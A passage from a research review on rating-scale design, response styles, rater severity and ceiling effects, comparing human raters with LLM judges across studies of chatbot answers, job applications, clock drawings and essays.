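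A scale can also lose precision at one end with little change in its overall correlations. Van Bebber and colleagues examined a Dutch distress questionnaire whose users routinely merge the top three of its five answers ("regularly", "often" and "very often or constantly") to limit the influence of people who favour extreme answers. Merging lowered the questionnaire's correlations with other measures by less than .02. But for people with medium or high distress, it raised the standard error of the estimated level by .10 to .25, on a scale where the standard deviation between people is about 1. Merging therefore makes it harder to identify the most distressed patients, and the loss is much larger than the small drop in correlations suggests. The same could be true of a danger scale that gives one score to everything from worrying to catastrophic.

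### Consistent habits and different raters

A reliability coefficient measures consistency, so a rater who habitually picks the top answer will look perfectly reliable. Van Bebber and colleagues cite Cronbach's warning that longer scales may raise reliability but also encourage such habits, making the scores less valid.

Kutscher and Eid (2024), in *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*, analysed answers from 6,836 American online workers to eight statements about well-being, such as "I am optimistic about my future." Each person first used a randomly assigned scale of 4, 6 or 11 points, then chose one of the three and answered again. By the usual coefficient, all three scales looked highly reliable (.90 to .93). Kutscher and Eid then fitted a model that groups people by how they use the scale, including a group with an extreme response style, and re-estimated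 reliability, taking those habits into account.

| Scale | 4 points | 6 points | 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned at random | .67 | .69 | .72 |
| Chosen by the respondent | .64 | .75 | .82 |

The longer scales now did better. However, the gain is larger in the second row, where raters chose their own scale, and those who chose 11 points may have been better at making fine distinctions. Random assignment rules this out in the first row, where the gain from 4 points to 11 is only .05.

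When people could choose their scale, about 46% chose six points, 30% chose eleven and 24% chose four. The scale they had used first made no significant difference to their choice. Among those assigned a scale, 46% used the four-point version roughly as intended, compared with 40% for the eleven-point version. Even the people who chose the eleven-point scale and used it well distinguished only about seven of its points.

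The best number of points also depends on the question. DeCastellarnau (2017), in *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, reviewed research on survey scales. Some studies found that scales measuring agreement with a statement did not improve beyond five points, while scales describing the thing being rated, for example from "bad" to "good", improved up to between 7 and 11 points. Most LLM judges' rubrics use the second kind of scale.

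### Labels and midpoints

A scale's designer also has to decide which points to label. An endpoint-only scale has labels only at its two ends, and a fully labelled scale has one for every point. *The Effect of Rating Scale Format on Response Styles* (Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert, 2010) compared the two formats on scales of 4, 5, 6 and 7 points, randomly assigning 1,207 Dutch-speaking men in Belgium to the eight combinations.

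To measure habits rather than opinions, they used 21 statements from unrelated marketing questionnaires. Each person's extremity score was

ln( (number of endpoint answers + 1) / (number of other answers + 1) )

so someone who picked an endpoint for 7 of the 21 statements would score ln(8/15), or −0.63. A similar formula compared the number of agreements with the number of disagreements.

Full labelling led people to give fewer extreme answers but to agree more with the statements, whatever they were about. Weijters and colleagues suggest that the labels draw attention to the points between the ends, and that spelling out "agree" strengthens people's wish to be agreeable. Full labelling also made people less likely to contradict themselves, for instance by disagreeing both with a statement that they loved a brand and with a statement that it was a very bad one.

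Adding a neutral midpoint also reduced extreme answers and contradictions, and it shifted answers toward agreement because it drew more people away from disagreeing than from agreeing. Going from five points to seven, by adding a third degree of agreement and disagreement, reduced extreme answers without shifting answers toward either side.

Some of that last reduction occurs simply because longer scales have more points to choose from. A rater who used every point equally often would pick an endpoint 50% of the time on a four-point scale, 40% on five points, 29% on seven, 20% on ten and 2% on a scale from 0 to 100. A lower endpoint share on a longer scale therefore doesn't show that the rater is less extreme.

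These effects are large enough to change a decision. The same survey asked whether people would like to try a product and whether they would consider buying it. Across the two questions and eight formats, the share who agreed ranged from 22.6% to 60.6%. A company that launches products only when half of customers agree could decide either way, depending partly on the format.

The evidence on full labelling is mixed. Most studies in DeCastellarnau's review found that it improved reliability, but a few found the opposite. In a second experiment, Weijters and colleagues asked 226 British adults how much they liked various activities, on a five-point scale, and how likely they were to do each one in the next two weeks, from 0% to 100%. For all nine activities analysed, liking ratings explained more of the variation in stated intentions when only the endpoints of the five-point scale were labelled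 than when every point was. One possible reason is that an endpoint-only scale looks more like the percentage scale. Weijters and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole result, but they call the experiment preliminary.

### The same patients on two scales

A survey at the University Hospital of Basel shows how much the share of top ratings can change when the same people answer on different scales. In *Designing questionnaires*, Dell-Kuster, Sanjuan and colleagues (2014) analysed responses from 2,400 patients who answered five questions twice, once with three or four labelled answers and once on a scale from 0 to 10 with labels only at the ends.

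| Question | Labelled answers | Chose the best label | Gave a 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses answered questions clearly | 3 | 80% | 48% |
| Doctors answered questions clearly | 3 | 77% | 54% |
| Treated with respect and dignity | 3 | 90% | 69% |
| Would return to the hospital | 4 | 73% | 67% |
| Quality of treatment | 4 | 57% | 52% |

The gaps are 21 to 32 percentage points for the questions with three labelled answers and only 5 or 6 for those with four. The number of points may not explain these gaps, because the labelled version also put the best answer first, while the numeric version put the worst first. "Yes, always", the best label for the question about nurses, may also be easier to choose than a perfect 10.

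On the numeric scale, 81% of patients answered the nurse question with an 8 or more, close to the 80% who chose "yes, always" on the labeled scale. Under the cutpoint model, the best label may have covered the top three numbers. But individual patients did not match numbers to labels this consistently, since the two sets of answers had a correlation of only .33.

Dell-Kuster and colleagues concluded that the longer scale had not substantially reduced the ceiling effect. On each question, roughly half or more of the patients still gave the highest score. They also cite a comparison by Garratt and colleagues in which a fully labelled five-point scale gave fairly symmetric scores with few at the top, while a ten-point scale labelled only at the ends gave highly skewed ones. A longer scale does not guarantee fewer top scores, and the wording of the top label may matter more than the number of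 points below it.

### Predictions for AI graders

If LLM judges behave like the human raters in these experiments, moving from three or four points to about seven should bring their scores closer to human scores, and further points should add little. Ties may still become less common beyond seven points, because even a small difference in score breaks a tie. Short scales may do less harm to an LLM judge's scores than to a person's if the developer averages the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, because the average can fall between two points on the scale.

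Developers can test whether a judge has the problem Cox described, where adding points to a scale adds noise, by having it score the same outputs several times on scales of different lengths and comparing the spread of repeated scores as a fraction of each scale's range. If the fraction grows with the number of points, there is probably a best scale length for that judge, and it may differ from one judge to another. If the fraction stays the same, extra points do no harm, though they may not help. The repeated scores have to be sampled from the judge's output distribution, because a judge that always reports its most likely score may look perfectly stable however unsure it is.

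Labeling every point on the scale should move scores away from the ends. It may also raise or lower scores overall, so a developer who adds labels should reset the threshold. The human tendency to agree with statements is less clearly a risk for a judge that rates quality from 1 to 10, since there is no statement to agree with, but it could matter more for checklists of yes-or-no questions. A demanding description of the top score, such as "an expert could not improve this answer", should reduce top scores more reliably than adding points to the scale.

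Several influences on human ratings probably don't apply to LLM judges. Preston and Colman worried that their respondents might get bored or careless from answering the same questions so many times, but a judge that gets each output in a fresh prompt has no earlier answers in its context. Seven-point scales owe much of their popularity to the psychologist George Miller's argument that people can distinguish only about seven levels of something at once. An LLM judge can refer back to the whole scale in its prompt, so seven may have no special importance for it. Page layout should matter less too. Weijters, Millet and Cabooter found in *Extremity in horizontal and vertical Likert scale format responses* that people answer more extremely when the options run down the page than when they run across it, partly because of the visual distance between the ends. A judge reading plain text doesn't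 see that distance.

DeCastellarnau reports that people who can give any number often pick multiples of 5. LLM judges could have the same habit, because language models learn from text that people wrote. A judge that scored only in multiples of 5 would use at most 21 different scores on a scale from 0 to 100, and fewer if it rarely used the lower half.

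## Response styles, rater severity and ceiling effects in human ratings

Two people can agree about an answer and still score it differently on the same scale. One may habitually choose the ends of scales, or may be harsher. If the answers are good enough, both people will reach the top score and be unable to rate better answers any higher. Any of these can produce many extreme scores, but each needs a different correction.

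### Separating habit from opinion

The simplest measure of extreme response style is the share of a person's questionnaire answers that fall at the ends of the scale. Huang (2016), in *Mixture Random-Effect IRT Models for Controlling Extreme Response Style on Rating Scales*, explains that if the same statements measure both opinion and response style, a person with very strong opinions scores high on both. For example, someone who strongly agrees with ten statements about feeling miserable may be miserable and have no general tendency to choose extreme answers.

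One solution is to count how often each person picks an endpoint on unrelated statements, as Weijters and colleagues did with 21 marketing statements. Few people feel strongly about everything, so someone who picks an endpoint for 15 of the 21 probably has a habit of doing so. According to Huang, though, irrelevant statements can make the questionnaire less valid. Some researchers instead rescale each person's answers to the same average and spread, but this also removes real differences, because a person who is happy with everything ends up with the same average as a person who is happy with nothing.

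Item response models separate habit from opinion statistically. They predict each answer from the person's level on the trait and from features of the statement. Huang builds on a model by Jin and Wang that adds one number for each person, ω:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = αθ − (β + ωτ_k)

The left side is the log-odds of choosing category k over the category below it. On the right, θ is the person's level on the trait, α is how strongly answers to the statement depend on the trait, β is how hard the statement is to agree with, and τ_k is the cutpoint between the two categories. An ω below 1 moves the cutpoints closer together, so the middle categories cover less of the range and the end categories cover more, while an ω above 1 spreads them out, so the person favours the middle.

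The table applies the model to three people who have the same opinion (θ = 1) and rate a statement on a 1–5 scale. The statement has α = 1, β = 0 and cutpoints at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.

| ω | Cutpoints after multiplying by ω | Chance of answering 1 or 5 | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.75 | 45% | 4.2 |
| 1 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 2 | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 6% | 3.5 |

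For three people with the opposite opinion (θ = −1), the averages would be 1.8, 2.1 and 2.5. Extreme style therefore raises high answers and lowers low ones, whereas leniency raises all answers. A single answer of 5 could result from either, so the model needs many answers from each person. In Huang's simulations, longer questionnaires and larger samples gave better estimates, and ignoring extreme style substantially changed how people ranked on the trait.

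Another family of models treats an answer as a series of decisions. Alarcon and Lee (2022), in *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles*, describe the version for five-point scales. The person first decides whether to choose the midpoint, then, if not, whether to agree or disagree, and then whether to do so strongly. Someone with an 80% chance of avoiding the midpoint, a 75% chance of then agreeing and a 40% chance of then choosing the extreme option would answer 5 with probability 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.4, or 24%. Doubling only the last chance raises this to 48% without changing how often the person agrees. This sequence suits agree-or-disagree statements, but a quality scale from 1 to 10 doesn't divide into such decisions as naturally.

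Careless answering can look like a response style. A person who ticks 5 for every item without reading has a very high endpoint share. In an online experiment that 743 people completed, Alarcon and Lee found only a modest overall relationship between carelessness and response styles, and its size depended on how they measured carelessness.

### How much these habits matter

The usual figure for the effect of such habits is up to 25% of the variation in scores, a finding by Wetzel and Carstensen that Kutscher, Crayen and Eid (2017) cite in *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage*. It covers several kinds of inappropriate scale use, including a preference for the midpoint and a tendency to agree with everything, so it isn't an estimate for extreme style alone. The habits also overlap, so it would be hard to give each its own share of the variation. In two studies that Kutscher and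 colleagues cite, extreme style correlated .59 and .72 with a general tendency to agree, and .41 and .62 with a general tendency to disagree.

Extreme response style is common. Kutscher and colleagues report that earlier studies found it in 25–30% of respondents. Their own analysis covered 7,036 Australian employees who rated five aspects of their jobs, such as pay and working hours, from 0 to 10. The best-fitting model divided the employees into three groups. The largest, with 40% of employees, distinguished up to six categories. The other two groups, with 33% and 27%, used even fewer and showed some kind of extreme response style.

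In the model, cutpoints that are out of order indicate avoided categories. Suppose the cutpoint between 6 and 7 is 1.25 and the one between 7 and 8 is 0.75. Then 7 is not the most likely answer at any level of satisfaction, because 6 is more likely than 7 below 1.25 and 8 is more likely than 7 above 0.75.

The two extreme groups together make up 60% of the sample, about twice the earlier figure. Some of this may reflect real opinions rather than habit, since the five questions were about one job and a person may love or hate most of it. Unrelated statements would have been a better test of habit.

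These habits can also create false relationships between variables. Huang gives the example of a depression questionnaire. People of lower socioeconomic status tend to have a more extreme response style, so if high depression scores partly reflect that style, the questionnaire will bias the estimated link between depression and status.

### The many-facet Rasch model

In questionnaires like these, people describe themselves. When raters score other people's work, their severity matters as well, and a rater's scores depend on both the rater and the work. The standard tool for separating the two is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends it for benchmarks in which judges score language models on a numeric scale. In terms of essays, the model is

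log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − s − d − τ_k

where:

- θ is the quality of the essay.
- s is the rater's severity. A higher s makes every step up the scale less likely.
- d is the difficulty of the criterion. Originality may be harder to score well on than spelling.
- τ_k is the cutpoint for moving from category k − 1 to category k, apart from any particular rater or criterion.

All four are in the same units, so one unit of severity cancels one unit of quality.

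Suppose two raters score three essays from 1 to 5 on a criterion with d = 0, and the cutpoints are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The table gives each rater's most likely score.

| Essay | Quality | Lenient rater (s = −1) | Severe rater (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 |

For essay C, the lenient rater's log-odds of giving a 5 over a 4 are 3 + 1 − 0 − 3 = 1, so a 5 is about 2.7 times as likely. The severe rater's log-odds are 3 − 1 − 0 − 3 = −1, so a 4 is about 2.7 times as likely. Both raters put the essays in the same order, but the lenient rater always scores them one category higher.

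Differences in severity can distort comparisons when the raters grade different essays. If the lenient rater grades only B and the severe rater grades only C, both essays get a 4, although C is two units better. The model can estimate the raters' severities and adjust for them, which puts C ahead, but only if the raters have some essays in common or other raters connect them through shared essays. Otherwise, a lenient rater looks the same in the data as one who happened to get good essays.

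Severity moves all of a rater's cutpoints by the same amount, while extreme style squeezes them together. The version above gives every rater the same τ_k, so it cannot represent a rater who overuses both ends of the scale. Such a rater could have a severity close to zero and look ideal.

Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, point out that the standard model also makes the strong assumptions that all raters are equally consistent and that all criteria separate strong work from weak equally well. Later versions relax these assumptions or allow for response styles. Mignemi and colleagues' version also lets a rater be harsher on some people than on others, lets a score depend on the person rated just before, and lets a rater's ability to tell strong work from weak change over a long session.

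Ratings can depend more on who gives them than on the work being rated. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) found that the reviewers explained substantially more of the variation in ratings than the papers did, including in an analysis that treated the ratings as ordered categories rather than exact numbers. (In Sunkavalli's study of LLM judges, the essays explained more of the variation than the judges did.) The reviewers also differed in how much weight they gave to different qualities of a paper. This part of the variation almost vanished when the analysts shuffled those qualities at random among the papers, so it was not an artefact of the statistical model. Correcting for severity would not remove these disagreements, because reviewers who value different qualities will rank the papers differently.

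### What happens at the top of the scale

Another essay, D, has a quality of 5. The severe rater and the lenient rater both most likely give it a 5, so the gap between their scores disappears even though neither rater's severity has changed. The lenient rater also gives C and D the same score.

A ceiling can distort comparisons between groups too. Suppose that, on a five-point scale, every answer in one group scores 3, while half the answers in a second group score 4 and half score 5. If every answer then improves by one point, the first group's average rises from 3 to 4. In the second group, the 4s become 5s but the 5s stay at 5, so the average rises only from 4.5 to 5, and the improvement appears to have helped the first group twice as much.

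Comparing two groups' changes in this way is called difference-in-differences, and here it gives a false effect of half a point. The size of the error depends on how many scores are already at the top. When every answer improves by one point, the observed gain equals the share of answers that started below 5. A group with three scores of 5 for every score of 3 also averages 4.5, but its observed gain would be only 0.25.

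Replacing the average with the share of scores at or above a threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the choice of threshold determines which group appears to improve more. The share of answers scoring at least 4 rises from 0% to 100% in the first group and stays at 100% in the second. The share scoring 5 stays at 0% in the first group and rises from 50% to 100% in the second. *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (2020) points out that a standard analysis at one threshold estimates just one of several possible effects. A five-point scale has four, one for each threshold, and reporting them all would at least show the disagreement.

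### Simulated and real trials

Medical researchers also face ceiling effects when they compare patients who start with different scores. *Improving the Analysis of KCCQ Endpoints in Heart Failure Clinical Trials* (Myte, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) examines a questionnaire that scores heart failure patients from 0 to 100, where higher is better. A patient who starts at 95 can gain at most 5 points, however well the drug works.

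Myte and colleagues simulated two trials of 4,000 patients each. The treatment had the same large underlying effect in both, but patients started with an average score of 40 in one trial and 60 in the other. The usual analysis gave a single benefit of about 10 points. When the benefit was allowed to vary with the starting score, it ranged from about 14 points for patients who started at 10 to about 6 for those who started at 90. The limits of the scale alone produced this difference, but a researcher could easily conclude that the treatment works better in sicker patients. The estimates also depended on who took part. At high starting scores, the benefit was 5.2 points in the trial with sicker patients and 4.6 in the other, where more patients reached 100.

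Their real example is less convincing. In a trial of a potassium-lowering drug, the usual analysis estimated a benefit of 2.6 points at every starting score. Three methods that let the benefit vary with starting score produced estimates of 6.4 to 6.8 points for patients who started at 30, and −0.2 to 1.0 for those who started at 70. But few patients finished at either limit of the scale, and the differences in benefit between starting scores were not statistically significant with any of the three methods. The pattern also remained under one of these methods, Tobit regression, which accounts for the limits and should have removed most of the pattern if the ceiling had caused it. The drug may help sicker patients more, or the pattern may be due to chance.

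### What a Tobit model repairs

A Tobit model assumes that each observed score Y comes from an underlying value Y* that has no limits. On a 0–100 scale,

Y = min(max(Y*, 0), 100)

The model uses the exact value of a score of 72, but for a score of 100 it uses only the probability that the underlying value, Y*, is 100 or more. It then estimates how much the treatment changes the average of Y*.

The difference from an ordinary comparison of averages can be large. The table shows the case where the underlying values follow a bell curve and an improvement raises each of them by half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a medium effect.

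| Scores at the ceiling before | Scores at the ceiling after | Observed rise in the average (standard deviations) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 0.42 | 15% |
| 20% | 37% | 0.36 | 28% |
| 30% | 49% | 0.30 | 39% |

A Tobit model would recover the full 0.5, on average, if its assumptions held. The ceiling is much less of a problem for researchers who only want to know whether there is any effect. It also narrows the spread of the scores, so in the last row the rise is still 0.45 of the observed standard deviation. Standardised effects are therefore a poor check for a ceiling, since they can look nearly normal when the effect in points has shrunk by more than a third.

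The documentation for *QuantileMix* (2026), a statistics package, warns that its corrected (Tobit) estimate is a change in the underlying average, not in the average of the observed scores. If the estimate is 0.5, the average score on a developer's dashboard will rise by less than 0.5.

Tobit models also make assumptions that a rating scale may not meet, such as that the underlying values follow a bell curve around the model's predictions, with the same spread throughout. The more scores sit at a limit, the more the result depends on this assumption. *A multiplier bootstrap score test for Tobit specification* (2026) mentions a well-known dataset on extramarital affairs in which 75% of the values are zero, so the data contain almost no information about the shape of three quarters of the curve. It argues that analysts should test whether the model fits before drawing conclusions from it, and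 proposes a way to do so. *QuantileMix* likewise warns that running a model without errors doesn't confirm its assumptions.

Tobit also assumes that answers with the top score can still differ in quality. That is reasonable if 5 means "very helpful", since some very helpful answers are better than others. But if 5 means "contains no errors", answers that deserve a 5 all have the same number of errors, and the model would be estimating differences that don't exist. Tobit also treats scores below the ceiling as exact measurements on an evenly spaced scale. This is a fair approximation for a 0–100 score that averages many questions, but a poor one for a single rating from 1 to 5. A model with cutpoints is more suitable for single ratings.

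Many top scores don't always distort a comparison. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested whether personalised AI-generated scenarios change people's attitudes, and one question, about how much people feel they benefit from science, drew many top scores. The share choosing the maximum was 27.4% in the placebo group and 27.6% in the treatment group, and ordinary regression and Tobit gave the same tiny effect of 0.02. If the ceiling had hidden a real improvement, more people in the treatment group should have reached the maximum. Comparing the two shares is quick and worth doing before fitting a more complicated model.

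### Artefacts in tests of language models

The same artefacts can appear when researchers test language models on rating scales. Audits often look for interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose two changes to a prompt each raise an underlying score by 0.3, starting from 3.0. Either change alone gives 3.3, which rounds to 3, but both together give 3.6, which rounds to 4. The changes look as though they work only in combination, even though their effects on the underlying score are additive.

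*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tested how often rounding and cutting off scores at the ends of a scale creates interactions that the underlying scores don't have. It built artificial datasets from models' answers so that the effects only added up, then rounded each value to a whole number and cut off anything beyond the ends of the scale. Its test for interactions should have raised a false alarm in 5% of datasets, but the rate was significantly higher in 19 of 20 settings. The excess alarms went away when the averages were made additive again and the rounding noise was kept, which showed that the test itself was sound. The interactions were therefore real, but only in the rounded answers, so an auditor has to decide whether a claim is about those answers or the underlying scores.

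How a judge uses the scale can also weaken or reverse a result. *CoMPASS* (2026) measures how far chatbots encourage users to treat them as friends or partners. Its planned tests subtract the scores of control conversations from those of conversations meant to bring out the behaviour. The effect was negative in 1 of 24 comparisons with one LLM judge and in 8 of 24 with another. The second judge rarely gave a 0, the score for responses that keep appropriate boundaries, and treated many such responses as neutral. It gave the control conversations an average of 1.21, compared with 0.29 from the first judge, which left less room for the other conversations to score higher.

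Both judges ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a correlation of .98. *CoMPASS* therefore relies on the ranking and treats the sizes of the effects as specific to the first judge. It calls the problem a floor effect, although in an ordinary floor effect many scores are at the bottom of the scale, and here almost none were. A Tobit model would be little help, because it corrects for scores piled up at a known limit.

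Researchers can also mistake another effect for a ceiling effect. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined whether a judge's score changes when the prompt includes an earlier score, and found that scores tended to fall. They fell by an average of 0.23 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.34) even away from the ceiling of 5, so the ceiling doesn't fully explain the fall. It could still contribute, since an answer that already scores close to 5 has much more room to fall than to rise. The fall may have been somewhat larger near the ceiling, but the estimate was too imprecise to tell.

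## Where the scores of LLM judges fall in practice

In published tests, LLM judges' scores seldom cluster at both ends of a scale. Scores for ordinary chatbot answers cluster a little below the top, while scores for clock drawings tend toward the middle. Most researchers report averages or agreement with humans and don't count how often a judge gave each score, so the share of scores at the endpoints is often missing.

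### Chatbot answers

Girrbach and colleagues took 5,000 prompts from the Tülu Preference Mixture, which pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. Twelve open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters judged both answers, once on a 1–5 scale and once on a 1–10 scale. Three of them (two sizes of Selene and one Prometheus model) had special training as judges. GPT-4's preferences served as the reference.

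Preferred answers nearly always got high scores, often above 8 out of 10. Rejected answers scored only slightly lower, and Qwen2.5 70B and Selene gave them an average between 7 and 8. Most scores fell between 7 and 9, so they clustered near the top of the scale rather than at the maximum. Girrbach and colleagues don't report how many answers got a 10. Their reference also can't show that a 7 was too high, because a preference between two answers doesn't measure how good either one is.

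The preferences show how many differences the judges missed. On the 1–5 scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs, and equal or higher in 92.6%. The difference, 42.5%, is the tie rate. In the remaining 7.4%, the rejected answer scored higher. The table gives tie rates calculated the same way for seven of the judges.

| Judge | 1–5: right | 1–5: tied | 1–5: wrong | 1–10: right | 1–10: tied | 1–10: wrong |
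|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Selene 70B | 50.0% | 43.8% | 6.2% | 56.4% | 34.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 29.4% | 62.2% | 8.4% | 42.7% | 39.7% | 17.6% |
| Llama 8B | 32.5% | 42.8% | 24.7% | 42.6% | 22.9% | 34.5% |
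| Prometheus 7B | 20.6% | 60.3% | 19.1% | 34.6% | 30.7% | 34.7% |

Even the lowest tie rate on the 1–5 scale is about twice the 20% minimum for random pairs, although two answers to the same prompt normally tie somewhat more often than that minimum.

All twelve judges tied less often on the longer scale, with tie rates of 23% to 48% instead of 43% to 69%. Llama 70B's tie rate fell by 15.4 points, while its rate of correct rankings rose by 11.1 points and its rate of wrong ones by 4.3. Prometheus's tie rate fell by 29.6 points, but its correct rankings rose by 14.0 points and its wrong ones by 15.6, which is no better than chance. A low tie rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge is good. On the 1–5 scale, Llama 8B tied about as rarely as Llama 70B but scored the wrong answer higher more than three times as often.

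Random variation probably broke some of those ties. When Girrbach and colleagues repeated the scoring, Llama 8B and Prometheus gave their most common score only 40–50% of the time, far less often than the most consistent judges. If nearly every answer scores between 7 and 9, a one-point change can reorder a pair.

The scores in UltraFeedback, a large collection of answers scored by an AI grader, do seem to pile up at the maximum. They lean so far toward it that Girrbach and colleagues kept only the rejected answers for one of their tests. Those answers averaged 3.32 out of 5.

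### Chief executives, job applicants and typists

A judge that scores good answers highly may be right, so a better test uses items that deserve a wide range of scores. Rilke and Sliwka (2026) ran three such tests in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, all with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on five-point scales.

Rilke and Sliwka first had GPT-5-mini rate how well the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had performed in 2024, given only each executive's name and company. On a scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", about 60% got the middle score, "meets expectations". Rilke and Sliwka then changed the scale so that each score stood for a fifth of the group, from 1 for the worst 20% to 5 for the best. The model put only 0.2% of the executives, or about one person, in the lowest fifth and 3.4% in the next. The average score was about 3.6, when it should have been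 3.0.

The test shows that the scores as a whole were too high, but not which ones were wrong, because nobody knows which executives belonged at the bottom. The second test used applications whose intended quality was known. GPT-5-mini wrote 200-word applications for three entry-level jobs at five levels of quality, and a separate copy of the model rated them without knowing the levels. On the verbal scale, the copy gave most of the weakest applications a 2 or 3 and most of the next level a 3 or 4, but it scored the best two levels more accurately. Each extra level of quality raised the rating by about 0.7 points. The judge used more of the scale on weak work, as expected if high scores were partly due to good answers, but it still rated that work too generously. The size of the error is uncertain because a model trying to write a terrible application may produce a mediocre one.

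Rating several items at once spread the scores out in both tests. When GPT-5-mini rated applications in groups of five on the scale based on fifths, it put close to 20% of them in each category. For the executives, the same combination raised the share in the lowest category to only 0.8%.

Rating items in groups of five lowered the applications' average rating by 0.27 points on the verbal scale and 0.49 on the other, but raised the executives' average by 0.21 and 0.11. If judges were generous only because they had nothing to compare an item with, grouping should have lowered both averages.

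Well-spread scores are also weak evidence of accuracy. Switching the applications from the verbal scale to fifths changed the average distance between rating and intended quality by only 0.01 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Rating in groups of five reduced the distance by about 0.2 points.

The third test had a factual answer. Online workers had typed out text from 100 hard-to-read images, ten to a page. GPT-5-mini rated each worker based on how many images they got right on one random page, along with the average and spread of all workers' results. On the verbal scale, it gave 56.5% of workers the middle score. On the scale based on fifths, it no longer gave too many middle scores or rated too generously, even though it rated each worker separately.

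Rilke and Sliwka also had GPT-5-mini estimate each worker's result over all ten pages, from 0 to 100. Its ratings closely followed the line

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × (percentage right on the page seen)

A worker with nine images right on that page got a rating of about 67, and a worker with one right got about 25. These ratings are close to the best possible estimates, even though they look like central tendency. The result on a single page depends partly on luck, so a worker who did very well on it probably did less well on the others. Avoiding the ends of a scale can therefore be correct when there is little evidence. People who saw the same information made much larger errors. They also rated workers almost 10 points higher when the rating decided the worker's bonus, while GPT-5-mini's ratings hardly changed.

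### Clock drawings

A lack of evidence explains a judge's scores less well when the judge sees the whole item. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet score drawings from a screening test for cognitive impairment, in which a person draws a clock showing ten past eleven. The scale runs from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate), and the prompt described every score. The researchers chose 597 drawings so that each human score appeared about 100 times.

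GPT-5 gave 92% of its scores within one point of the human score, but it usually didn't match people's scores of 0 and 5. Of the 97 drawings that people scored 0, it gave 34 a 0 and 57 a 1. Of the 100 that people scored 5, it gave 22 a 5 and 60 a 4. Including those it gave to drawings that people scored 1 or 4, GPT-5 gave 84 scores of 0 or 5, while people gave 197. It may have given a few more to drawings that people scored 2 or 3, but 0s and 5s probably made up about 14% of its scores, compared with 33% of people's.

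Any imperfect judge will make some errors toward the middle, because an error at the end of a scale can only go inward. GPT-5 should therefore be compared with another imperfect judge. Zhang and colleagues trained an image model on thousands of human-scored drawings, and 25.6% of its scores were errors toward the middle, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. GPT-5 has an extra pull toward the middle, but most of its inward errors are of a kind that the trained model also makes.

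The errors at the two ends seem to have different causes. GPT-5 gave a 0 to 34 of the drawings that people scored 0 but to only 2 of those they scored 1, so it could tell the groups apart, but its lowest cutpoint was too low. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that people scored 5 and to 26 of those they scored 4, which suggests that it did not separate 4s from 5s the way the human scorers did. Zhang and colleagues instead take the 26 as evidence that GPT-5 can give top scores but holds back. That is less likely, because a judge that only held back would still give more 5s to the better drawings.

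Examples had the effect this explanation predicts. When the prompt included 30 scored drawings, five for each score, the share of 5s that GPT-5 got right rose from 22% to 52%, while the share of 0s rose only from 35% to 41%. Zhang and colleagues also tried removing the medical language, in case it was making the model cautious, but accuracy on the 5s fell to 5% and accuracy on the 0s hardly changed.

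The other judges look harsh as well as compressed, because they gave failing scores to more good drawings than a mild pull toward the middle would explain. The test treats a score of 3 or less as a sign of impairment. Among drawings that people scored 4 or 5, GPT-5 gave 19% a 3 or less, compared with 55% for GPT-5.4, 69% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 72% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Essays

Researchers who study automatic essay grading often say that LLM judges avoid very high and very low scores. *MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou et al., 2026) tested this on two sets of American school essays, with separate scores for traits such as ideas and organisation. It selected the cases in which at least one human rater had given the lowest or highest possible score, 2,474 in one set and 67 in the other. A single LLM judge came within one point of the extreme score in 47.7% and 52.0% of these cases, respectively.

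Human-scored examples helped here too, raising the share within one point to 56.6% and 60.8%. It rose further, to 75.3% and 85.5%, when a separate judge with examples scored each trait. The full system, in which two other models first argued for and against the essay, reached 79.5% and 88.3%.

The selection of cases exaggerates the bias. If one rater gave an essay the top score and another gave it a lower one, the fairest score may be somewhere in between, and a perfect judge would then appear to avoid the extreme. The human raters often disagreed. In the larger set, their agreement ranged from .54 to .69 across traits, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

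Other errors in the same study look more like severity. Keramati and colleagues examined 173 cases in which the human raters agreed to within a point and the full system missed their average by more than a point. The system scored 146 of these too low. In 46 of them, it treated the placeholders that hide names and dates as mistakes by the student.

### Models that answer surveys

The lowest shares of endpoint answers come from models that answer questionnaires in place of people. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) compared 263 Lithuanian employees with 47 language models. Each model received the profiles of 100 of the employees and answered 68 questions about work in the role of each one, on five- or seven-point scales.

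| Respondent | Share at the endpoints | Share at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 27% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.4% | 33% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 45% |
| Median of the 47 models | 3% | 38% |
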